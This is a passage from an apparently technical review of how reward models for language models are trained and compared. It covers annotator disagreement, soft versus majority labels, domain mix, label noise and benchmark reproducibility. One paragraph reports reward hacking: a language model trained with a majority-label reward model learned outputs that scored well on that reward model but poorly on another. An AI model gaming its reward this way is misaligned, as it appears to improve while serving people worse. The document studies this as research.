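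The researchers then read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them by apparent cause. One dispute can have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
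| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences. This matters most for length. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but in this study individuals often disagreed about how long an answer should be. A majority vote produces the same label whether three of five annotators prefer the longer answer or all five do.

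The conclusion is plausible, but the method can't rule out carelessness as a cause of the disputes. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and three researchers who labelled the same 50 disputes from each dataset reached moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Many pairs on which everyone agreed must also differ in length or format, so an annotator who clicked at random on one of them could create a dispute that looks like one about length. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help distinguish taste from carelessness, because only taste should persist.

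### Whether reward models register disagreement

A reward model that has learned that people disagree about a pair should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every individual judgment, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 where most called a tie. Training on every judgment lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. Keeping the disagreement reduced the margins, as the formula predicts, but it did so on agreed pairs too. Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained on every judgment still had similar margins on disputed and agreed pairs.

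A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged ratings showed a similar pattern. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, larger than on disputed pairs in general.

The researchers also used small margins to pick out disputed pairs. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with every judgment. On HelpSteer2, it scored 0.482 and 0.489. Small margins therefore did no better than guessing at identifying the pairs people disagreed on.

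Part of the problem is that a single score per response can't distinguish two dull answers that nobody cares about from two answers that each have passionate supporters. In both cases, the two answers should get similar scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Its AUROC for identifying disagreement was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it was almost as accurate as the ordinary models. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 0.648. These scores are modest, so much of the disagreement can't be predicted from the text, at least by a model of this size trained on so few pairs.

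A dataset labelled by one AI judge instead of several annotators doesn't record where people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of responses from MultiPref, with ties allowed. It picked a winner about as often when annotators had disagreed (73.8 per cent of pairs) as when they had agreed (73.1 per cent). When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the response that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. Anyone who builds a dataset with one AI judge therefore adopts its preference about refusals, perhaps without noticing.

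### Soft labels against majority labels on four datasets

Fang and colleagues tested most directly whether the choice of label matters across datasets. They trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using either soft labels or majority labels from the same judgments. The training sets had about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM, where the judgments come from ten reward models instead of annotators. They dropped evenly split pairs and tested every model on RewardBench and on PPE's user votes.

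| Training data | Model size | RewardBench, soft | RewardBench, majority | PPE, soft | PPE, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
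| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% |

On RewardBench, soft labels did better in five of these eight settings and majority labels in three. A team that trained a 3B model on MultiPref alone would have recommended majority labels, while one that used HelpSteer3 would have recommended soft labels. On PPE, the two kinds of label scored within about a point of each other in all but one setting.

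The evidence doesn't yet show that the ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. The ranking also changes with model size on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and Fang and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, without error bars. Results from *ResponseRank* give a rough idea of the noise. In 30 runs on MultiPref, a gain of 0.6 points on RewardBench 2 had a p-value of 0.414, which implies that the gap between two single runs typically varies by about four points. If the noise is similar in Fang and colleagues' results, only the 13.9-point gap for the smallest model on MultiPref stands out. The soft-label model did worse than guessing there, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of soft labels.

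Small models may struggle with soft labels on MultiPref because its annotators disagree more than HelpSteer2's. The soft labels therefore set smaller target margins, and a small model trained on 8,000 examples may not learn such fine differences reliably. Repeating each setting with ten seeds would show whether the effect is real or just variation between runs.

The results for calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, are more consistent. Fang and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual label. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25. On PPE, soft labels gave a better Brier score than majority labels in six of the eight settings and an equal one in the seventh. Only the 8B model on HelpSteer2 did better with majority labels, at 0.235 against 0.248. Models trained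 on majority labels scored worse than a constant 50 per cent prediction in six settings, and models trained on soft labels scored worse than it in three.

Overconfidence was most severe with PersonalLLM. The 3B model trained on it had an average loss on PPE of 1.25 with majority labels and 0.73 with soft labels, compared with 0.69 for always giving even odds. The two versions had almost the same accuracy, 59.5 and 59.2 per cent, so comparing collapse methods by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

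Fang and colleagues also used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to choose among a small language model's responses and to train it. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results on 500 prompts. Soft and majority labels performed similarly when the reward models only picked the best of up to 64 responses. In reinforcement learning with the majority-label reward model, the language model soon began producing responses that scored well on that reward model but badly on UltraRM, a failure known as reward hacking. For the same model size and dataset, majority labels had scored 4.2 points higher on RewardBench, so higher benchmark accuracy went with worse training. The finding comes from one dataset, was measured with another reward model, and needs replication on the other three datasets.

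Fang and colleagues' main proposal gives each response a mean score and a variance. Preferences alone do not fully determine these values, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two labels that record whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold. With these labels, the 3B models trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 73.2 per cent for a mean-and-variance model without them.

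It is not clear that better treatment of disagreement caused this gain. The threshold labels came from either a Skywork reward model, which scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench itself, or two DeepSeek models, so the new models may have improved mainly by learning from a stronger judge. Giving an ordinary Bradley-Terry model the same labels would help separate the two explanations.

### Using agreement without copying it

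A soft label trains the reward model to predict the annotators' exact split. With four or five annotators, that split is a rough estimate of how people in general would split. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, all five members of a panel will prefer it about a third of the time, and training on the resulting label will wrongly push the model towards an unlimited reward margin.

*ResponseRank* uses agreement only to put pairs in order. For a unanimous pair with margin s₁ and a three-to-one pair with margin s₂, it maximises

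e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 stands for a margin of zero, so the formula rewards a model for picking both winners and for giving the unanimous pair the larger margin. If the unanimous pair's margin is 1.5 and the other pair's is 0.5, the product is 0.39 and the loss is 0.94. If the margins are swapped, the product is 0.19 and the loss is 1.67. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases.

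On MultiPref, this method beat the standard loss by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 seeds, and matched the standard result with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Using annotators' statements that a preference was clear or slight gained only the statistically insignificant 0.6 points mentioned above. The time annotators took to answer didn't help, possibly because they were also filling in other questions. The experiment is good evidence that agreement contains useful information, but only on one dataset. Its main comparison also has no soft-label model, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordering pairs is better than matching the split.

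Another option is to give disputed pairs less weight. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) does this for DPO by multiplying the margin in the loss by 2q − 1, where q is the soft label, the share of judgments favoring the preferred response. This weight is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.2 for a 60 to 40 split and 0 for an even one. With a soft label of 0.6 and a margin of 1, the ordinary soft-label loss narrows the margin with a gradient of 0.13, while the weighted loss widens it with a gradient of 0.09. The researchers argue that an even split often means both responses are fine, so training need not make the language model equally likely to produce them. In their experiments, ordinary soft labels did poorly when most labels showed only moderate confidence. Those labels came from a language model's simulated judgments, so the result may not carry over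 to separate reward models trained on human votes.

Halpern and colleagues preserve the disagreement by training several reward models, each of which always picks a winner. When judgments on a pair split 60 to 40, a single model has a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16. Two models that pick opposite winners, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, have no error when combined. They train the first model on soft labels and each later one on the remaining error, and the improvement levels off at about six models.

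A single model that always picks a winner is a weak baseline, though. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.41 also predicts 60 per cent, so it has no error on that pair. Having several reward models helps later, when a developer trains a separate language model on each one, because training on a single score would still favour B whether the margin is 0.41 or 4.

### When a single label is enough

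Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and annotators sometimes miss it. If each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of five annotators is right 94 per cent of the time. For a coding question, the two dissenting votes in a three-to-two split are probably mistakes, and training a reward model to predict them has little benefit.

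There is also a practical argument for single labels. A developer who releases one chatbot has to choose one response, and with enough data, soft and majority labels lead to the same choice in any pair considered alone. The size of the margin doesn't matter if the reward model is used only to pick the better of two responses.

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the margin. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, so a margin of 4 justifies a much larger change than a margin of 0.41. A majority label on a disputed pair can therefore push the model a long way towards something that 40 per cent of people dislike. Fang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning result is consistent with this.

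There is a good case for storing every judgment and a reasonable one for training on soft labels when the probabilities or margins will be used, but no good evidence that either choice reliably gives higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also found differences that are small for a test of 500 pairs. Majority labels beat training on every judgment by 1.5 points on MultiPref and 0.5 on HelpSteer2, and on HelpSteer2 the order reversed for models trained to predict ratings.

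### Merging the test labels

A test set with several judgments per pair needs a collapse method as well, and this choice is separate from the one for training. Suppose half of the test pairs are unanimous and the other half split three to two. Two invented reward models pick the majority's choice at these rates:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 90% | 88% |
| Disputed pairs | 55% | 65% |
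| Accuracy on majority labels | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on individual judgments | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy without disputed pairs | 90% | 88% |

Model Y is four points ahead, level, or two points behind, depending only on how the researcher merges the test labels. The highest possible score also changes, from 100 per cent on majority labels to 80 per cent on individual judgments, because two of the five annotators reject the majority's choice in every disputed pair.

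Zhang and colleagues recommend dropping disputed prompts from general benchmarks that use an AI judge. They used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, one such benchmark. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied. A developer whose chatbot refuses such requests on principle would lose points for a reasonable policy. In a study comparing ways to merge judgments into one label, however, dropping disputed prompts would remove the pairs on which the methods differ most.

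Halpern and colleagues suggest measures that suit soft test labels. One is regret, the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the model's choice. Choosing A in the five-rating example has a regret of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, while accuracy on majority labels counts it as a complete error. Another is the Brier score against the observed split. This score never reaches zero in practice, because a small panel's split differs from the population's by chance. With five annotators and a true share of 60 per cent, even a perfect prediction has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5, or 0.048. Brier scores from datasets with different numbers of annotators are therefore comparable only after subtracting this sampling error.

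RewardBench and PPE have one label per pair, so neither can directly show whether a reward model predicts how a group of annotators would split. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 include individual judgments, which allow a better test. A team could build soft, majority and unanimous versions of each training set, train models on each version with several random seeds, and score every model on all three versions of the held-out labels. An advantage that appears only when the training and test labels follow the same rule would come from how the judgments were merged.

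## How subject matter and response pairs change results

Two preference datasets with similar judges and the same collapse method can still produce different reward models, because their prompts or responses differ. The datasets may differ in domain mix, which is the proportion of prompts that involve chat, safety, code, mathematics and other subjects. They may also differ in how the responses in each pair compare. The two responses may come from one language model or two, they may be close in quality or far apart, and one may be an edited copy of the other.

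Zhao notes that the rejected response may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a generator designed to produce bad answers, or a person. Its source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

| How the builder makes the pair | Typical difference | What a reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from one strong model | Both work, but one has more comments | Taste in coding style |
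| One sample each from a strong and a weak model | One works and the other doesn't run | Gross errors, and the habits of the two models |
| A correct response and an edited copy | The copy has "<" in place of ">" | How to spot a small error |

All three pairs count as code, but a reward model trained on pairs like the first may still do badly on a coding benchmark made up of pairs like the third.

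### More data against more relevant data

In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, about 55,000 Arena votes and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. The base models were OPT-350M, TinyLlama-1B, Llama 2 7B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They dropped ties from the Arena votes. They also dropped all examples longer than 512 tokens, so their results apply only to short conversations.

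Reward models gained the most held-out accuracy from each doubling of the training data on PKU-SafeRLHF. They needed at least half of that dataset to reach 95 per cent of their final accuracy, compared with 10 to 25 per cent of HH-RLHF. Dataset size explains part of this difference, because half of PKU-SafeRLHF's 30,000 pairs is about as many as 10 per cent of HH-RLHF's 140,000. The Arena set is a fairer comparison because it is closer in size to PKU-SafeRLHF, and accuracy on it levelled off sooner. The larger base models gained less from each doubling, but the order of the datasets stayed the same.

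On RewardBench, a dataset's relevance to the task mattered more than its size. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback scored highest in chat, those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF in safety, and those trained on HH-RLHF in reasoning, regardless of the number of training pairs. Shen and colleagues report that models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than models trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety.

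PKU-SafeRLHF consists mostly of safety questions, which easily explains its lead in safety. Its connectivity with that part of the test is probably high. HH-RLHF's lead in reasoning is more surprising, since its crowdworkers mostly asked for everyday help or tried to provoke harmful answers. The response pairs may explain it, because HH-RLHF has many pairs of similar responses and some of RewardBench's coding pairs differ only by a small bug. But the lead may also be noise, because Shen and colleagues found in a related experiment that most of their models were too weak at reasoning for a proper comparison.

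### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of five datasets and tested each model on all five. The datasets were the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF, WebGPT's questions, OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and OASST1, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Training on one dataset often hurt accuracy on the others.

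The researchers also trained one model on all five datasets together, and tried averaging the scores of the five separate models. The table gives mean accuracy over the five test sets. In the second column, each separate model was scored only on the test set that matches its training data.

| Base model | Separate models | One model for all | Average of the five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.6% | 54.9% |
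| Pythia 2.8B | 65.4% | 64.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% | 70.1% | 58.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 70.9% | 53.4% |

Combining the datasets lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about three points but didn't lower the accuracy of the two largest. A claim that mixed data harms accuracy could therefore hold for a small reward model but not a large one. Mixing can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. When the 13B model trained on all five datasets, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and actual outcomes rose from 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points.

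Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor results of averaging to conflicts between the datasets' preferences. Some of the problem may instead come from scale, because separately trained reward models don't share one and the model with the largest margins will dominate the average. The five datasets also differ in judges, prompts and response pairs, so the study can't show which of these differences made transfer difficult.

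### Reversing 30 per cent of the labels

Reward models can stay fairly accurate when many of their training labels are wrong, but how much accuracy they lose varies between datasets. Shen and colleagues reversed the labels of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when 30 per cent of the labels were reversed.

| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat |
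|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Arena votes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

A reward model can stay accurate despite random label errors because they shrink a preference without reversing it. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed, an 80 per cent preference becomes 62 per cent, and the margin falls from 1.39 to 0.49. For a 60 per cent preference, the margin falls from 0.41 to 0.16, which is small enough for a modest estimation error to reverse the order. Confidence therefore falls on every pair, but new mistakes appear mainly on the close ones.

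The predictions on RewardBench fit this account. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 for every dataset and base model. This happened faster with HH-RLHF and the Arena votes, and they suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were already noisier. If 20 per cent of those labels were wrong, reversing another 30 per cent at random would make 38 per cent wrong and shrink the 80 per cent preference to 57. But initial noise can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on the Arena votes also lost confidence quickly but kept most of their accuracy.

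Percentages of peak accuracy understate the loss in accuracy, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. Zeng and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy on the two halves of HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B. If the peak in this experiment was similar, 78.9 per cent of it is about 58 per cent, so the reward model lost roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. With the same peak, UltraFeedback's 93.3 per cent would mean an accuracy of 69 per cent and a loss of about a fifth of that advantage.

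The 78.9 per cent figure is also well below the others in its row. Both smaller models kept about 90 per cent on HH-RLHF, and the chat version of the same model kept 92.7 per cent, perhaps because Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset. The table has no error bars, so a single bad run could account for much of the gap. There is stronger evidence that UltraFeedback tolerates noise better than HH-RLHF, because this holds for all four base models, though only narrowly for the chat version.

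Label noise can appear to improve a reward model. On RewardBench, the calibration error of a model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, because the noise corrected some of the model's overconfidence. But a model that always predicts 50 per cent would have no calibration error on evenly balanced test pairs, and it could not tell which response was better, so researchers should report calibration alongside accuracy.

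A repeat of the experiment could borrow its design from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a label-swapping study with 56 reward models. The researchers trained DeBERTa and Gemma models under seven conditions, with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. They measured accuracy and margins separately on 8,552 held-out pairs and described the fall in the margin with the curve

m(s) = m₀ / (1 + e^(k(s − s₅₀)))

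Here s is the share of swapped labels, m₀ is the original margin, k sets how steeply the margin falls, and s₅₀ is the share at which the margin has halved. Estimating s₅₀ for several datasets would let researchers compare their tolerance of noise without the problem of the guessing baseline. With ample data and an 80 per cent preference in every pair, the margin should halve when about 22 per cent of the labels are swapped, long before accuracy falls.

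### Similar and dissimilar responses

Builders often assume that a reward model learns more from two very different responses than from two similar ones. To test this, Shen and colleagues used a small language model to convert each response into an embedding, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

HH-RLHF had many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, as expected for a dataset whose responses come from one family of models. But using many models doesn't guarantee dissimilar responses. Many models wrote the responses in the Arena votes, and similar pairs still outnumbered dissimilar ones.

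The researchers next trained reward models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on equally many random pairs. The results varied by base model and dataset. Dissimilar pairs often raised the held-out accuracy of OPT-350M, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. Shen and colleagues suggest that the embedding model may be too small to detect differences that a large reward model can detect, or that the value of a pair may depend on what the base model has already learned.

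Embedding similarity also doesn't reliably show how much two responses differ in quality. Two essays on the same subject can have nearly identical embeddings even if one gets every date wrong. Filtering pairs by similarity may change the mix of domains too, since answers to a factual question have less room to differ than short stories do. A better test would sort pairs within each domain by both similarity and difference in quality.

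### Training on parts of HelpSteer3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA made the most detailed recent comparison of training data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They divided their dataset into 18,638 general pairs, 4,918 in science and mathematics (STEM), 8,857 in code and 8,063 in languages other than English. They then trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on different combinations of these subsets and on three other datasets, tuning the learning rate for each dataset.

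The table gives percentage accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In JudgeBench, a judge must tell correct responses from incorrect ones. "English" means the general, STEM and code subsets together, and INF-ORM is a compilation of earlier datasets.

| Training data | RM-Bench: chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall | JudgeBench: coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 79.9 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
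| Multilingual | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 69.4 |
| All four subsets | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 68.9 |
| All but code | 67.7 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 88.0 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| All but STEM | 72.5 | 75.8 | 66.6 | 93.4 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| All but general | 74.0 | 74.1 | 66.2 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| General only | 71.9 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
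| STEM only | 70.9 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 94.3 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 67.3 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 89.8 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 54.8 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM | 76.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-80K | 70.3 | 69.3 | 60.6 | 94.2 | 73.6 | 57.1 | 64.9 |

The domain of a reward model's training prompts poorly predicted the domains in which it did well. The model trained only on code scored lower on code than the model trained only on STEM, on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Removing the code subset from the full dataset raised accuracy on RM-Bench's code section from 66.1 to 68.4 per cent and left JudgeBench's coding score unchanged.

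Wang and colleagues suspect that the code subset measures something different from the benchmarks' coding questions, which test only whether the solution is correct. NVIDIA's annotators also had to consider comments and coding style. Results on RM-Bench support this explanation. The code-only model was right on 94.0 per cent of pairs where the correct response also had the more attractive style, the best of all the models in the table, but on only 52.2 per cent of pairs where the incorrect response had the more attractive style.

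The English and multilingual models differed in a similar way. When both responses were concise, each model picked the correct one about 85 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues replaced the incorrect response with a longer version, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent for the English model and 78.3 per cent for the multilingual one.

This difference can't be attributed to the languages themselves, because the subsets also differed in their annotators and prompts. One company supplied annotators for the three English subsets and another for the multilingual subset, and some of the multilingual prompts came from a different source. The English annotators gave strong preferences more often, while the multilingual annotators more often gave slight ones. The guidelines also favored the shorter response when two seemed tied, which may have reduced the preference for length in a subset with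 many close pairs.

Wang and colleagues correctly say that their best models beat those trained on the best rival dataset by more than five points on both benchmarks, but the gain on RM-Bench comes from the multilingual model and the gain on JudgeBench comes from the English one. Training on all of HelpSteer3 beat training on HelpSteer2 by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. The claim that HelpSteer3 is the better training set therefore depends on which part of it one uses.

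The multilingual reward model scored higher than the English one on RM-Bench but produced a weaker chatbot. When Wang and colleagues used the two models for reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with the English model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, and the one trained with the multilingual model scored 69.8. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each run used the prompts its reward model had trained on, and the learning rates differed.

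### Changing the mix on purpose

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, separates the domain of the prompts from the contrast between the responses. Its developers started with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts and tested the effect of each domain. In some runs, they combined 50,000 examples from that mix with 50,000 from a single domain, keeping the total the same. Adding prompts from a domain did not consistently improve results in that domain. Their explanation is that the contrast between the two responses doesn't reliably follow the subject of the prompt. They trained language models directly with DPO, so the results are only indirect evidence about separate reward models.

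Data from outside the preference dataset can also improve a model's judgment. *URPO* (2025) trained one language model both to answer prompts and to judge answers, and varied the proportions of preference pairs, reasoning problems and instructions. The model needed preference data to become a useful judge, but adding reasoning problems improved its judgments more than preference data alone did, and further preference data helped less and less.

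It remains unclear whether a broader mix of training data is better. *Omni-Reward* (2025) compares training on text, on responses to images, and on generated images and video. Training on one kind of data improved results only marginally, while training on mixed data generalised much better. However, the mixture presumably also contained more examples. In HelpSteer3, by contrast, adding the multilingual subset to the English subsets lowered accuracy from 79.9 to 78.5 per cent on RM-Bench and from 73.7 to 68.9 per cent on JudgeBench.

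The penalty for mixing may depend on the kind of reward model. Wang and colleagues also trained models that write a critique before giving a score. Adding the multilingual subset changed these models' RM-Bench accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised their JudgeBench accuracy from 73.4 to 75.1. But they were trained from a different base model, so the critiques may not be the only reason for the different result.

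An experiment to separate the effects of subject matter and response pairs needs four training sets of equal size, with the same judges for all four. Two sets would consist mainly of chat prompts and two mainly of code. For each subject, one set would pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the other would pair a correct answer with a subtly faulty copy. If training on pairs with faulty copies improves accuracy on small coding errors even when the prompts are mainly chat, the response pairs matter more than the subject matter.

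### How a new mix can reverse a result

The mix of the test set matters as well. Suppose methods A and B have the following accuracies in each domain, on every dataset.

| | Chat | Code | Overall, 80% chat and 20% code | Overall, 20% chat and 80% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 60% | 76.0% | 64.0% |
| Method B | 74% | 70% | 73.2% | 70.8% |

A researcher using the first mix would report that A is 2.8 points better. A second team using the other mix would find B ahead by 6.8 points and might conclude that the finding had failed to replicate, even though the results within each domain were identical. If c is the share of chat in the test, A's lead is 6c − 10(1 − c) points, which is zero when c is 62.5 per cent.

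When two reward models are tested on the same mix of domains, the overall gap between them is the average of their gaps within each domain, weighted by the domains' shares. If one model leads in every domain, it also leads overall. This may not hold if the models face different mixes, as they do when researchers test each one on its own dataset's held-out split. Suppose one model gets 85 per cent of chat pairs and 65 per cent of code pairs right, and another gets 83 and 62. The first model is better at both, but if its test is 80 per cent code and the other model's is 80 per cent chat, it scores 69.0 per cent overall against 78.8.

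In the HelpSteer3 results, the code-only model beat the model trained on all four subsets on JudgeBench, by 72.0 to 68.9 per cent. It led on knowledge questions by 74.0 to 63.0 but trailed on coding by 54.8 to 71.4. JudgeBench's overall score gives every pair equal weight, and about 44 per cent of the pairs test knowledge while 12 per cent test coding. If the four domains had equal weight instead, the model trained on all subsets would lead by 71.5 to 70.5.

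RM-Bench gives its four domains equal weight, so chat counts for a quarter of the score although it supplies only about a tenth of the prompts. The multilingual model's lead over the English model depends on chat, since the English model is 0.3 points ahead on average across the other three domains. On a mix that might suit a programming assistant, with 45 per cent mathematics, 45 per cent code and 5 per cent each of chat and safety, the English model would lead by 77.5 to 76.2. The English model's lead on JudgeBench depends less on how the domains are weighted, because it matches or beats the multilingual model in all four.

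### Reporting results by domain

A replication should report each method's accuracy in every domain, with the number of test pairs. It should also give an overall score on the dataset's own mix and another on a mix that is the same for all the datasets. The second score is

overall accuracy = Σ w_d × a_d

where a_d is the accuracy in domain d and w_d is that domain's share of the common mix. Researchers should choose the shares before they see the results, because with enough freedom they could pick a mix that favours either method.

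Reweighting makes the overall score less precise. An accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, compared with under 4 on its 154 knowledge pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight raises the standard error of the overall score from about 2.4 to 2.8 points. The increase is much larger if the common mix gives a large weight to a domain for which the new dataset has only a few dozen pairs. Reweighting cannot make up for a domain that is missing altogether.

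This calculation adjusts only the test mix. A different training mix can also change the accuracy within each domain, as happened with mathematics when Wang and colleagues removed the STEM subset. To check whether the training mix explains a failed replication, researchers can draw training sets with the same domain shares from both datasets and retrain. They can also weight the training pairs instead of discarding some. Driss and colleagues reached a test loss of 0.578 on a STEM target set by weighting all their Arena votes, compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept only selected pairs.

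The domains must also mean the same thing in both datasets. RewardBench puts mathematics and code together under "reasoning", while RM-Bench separates them. Applying one classifier to all the prompts solves this problem, but a prompt classifier can't distinguish a pair of coding responses in which one has a subtle bug from a pair that differs only in its comments. Researchers should also record which models wrote the two responses and whether one is an edited copy of the other, then break down the results within each domain by type of pair.

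## What counts as a successful replication

When a second team repeats a comparison on a new dataset, the gap between the two methods will almost never be exactly the same, even if the domains match. The team needs a rule for how close the new gap must be to the original to count as a successful replication. A reproduction needs such a rule too, because the same reward model can get different accuracies on the same test pairs.

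### The same model on the same data

*A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that a reward model's measured accuracy changed with batch size, the number of texts the computer processes at once, which should affect only speed. Lambert's team had released a command-line tool that measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in any preference dataset. A user ran it three times with one model on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, changing only the batch size. Accuracy was 42.9 per cent with a batch size of one, 47.6 with two and 48.0 with three. (The model, Beaver's cost model, estimates how harmful a response is, so accuracy below 50 per cent is unsurprising.)

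Lambert's team found several causes, most of them outside its own code:

- The software cuts long texts to a maximum length. With one Mistral-based reward model, this removed the marker at the end of the text, where the model reads off its score.
- The software for DeBERTa, a family of language models, mishandled batches without giving a warning. Five copies of one text in the same batch got scores from −1.98 to −2.74.
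- Many public reward models output several numbers where the tool expects one score.
- The user had formatted the conversations differently from the model's training data.
- Small numerical differences creep in when a computer groups its calculations differently, and they affect nearly all modern language models.

The team stopped the tool from truncating texts, moved the padding from the end to the beginning, and made the tool report the average margin. The table shows the accuracies on 985 pairs at the batch sizes Lambert tried.

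| Reward model | Lowest | Highest | Net change in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, before the changes | 43.1% | 47.7% | 45 |
| Beaver, after the changes | 46.5% | 47.9% | 14 |
| Beaver, after the changes and with the right format | 45.2% | 46.1% | 9 |
| An older OpenAssistant model | 59.0% | 60.0% | 10 |
| A strong, correctly built model | 76.4% | 77.6% | 11 |

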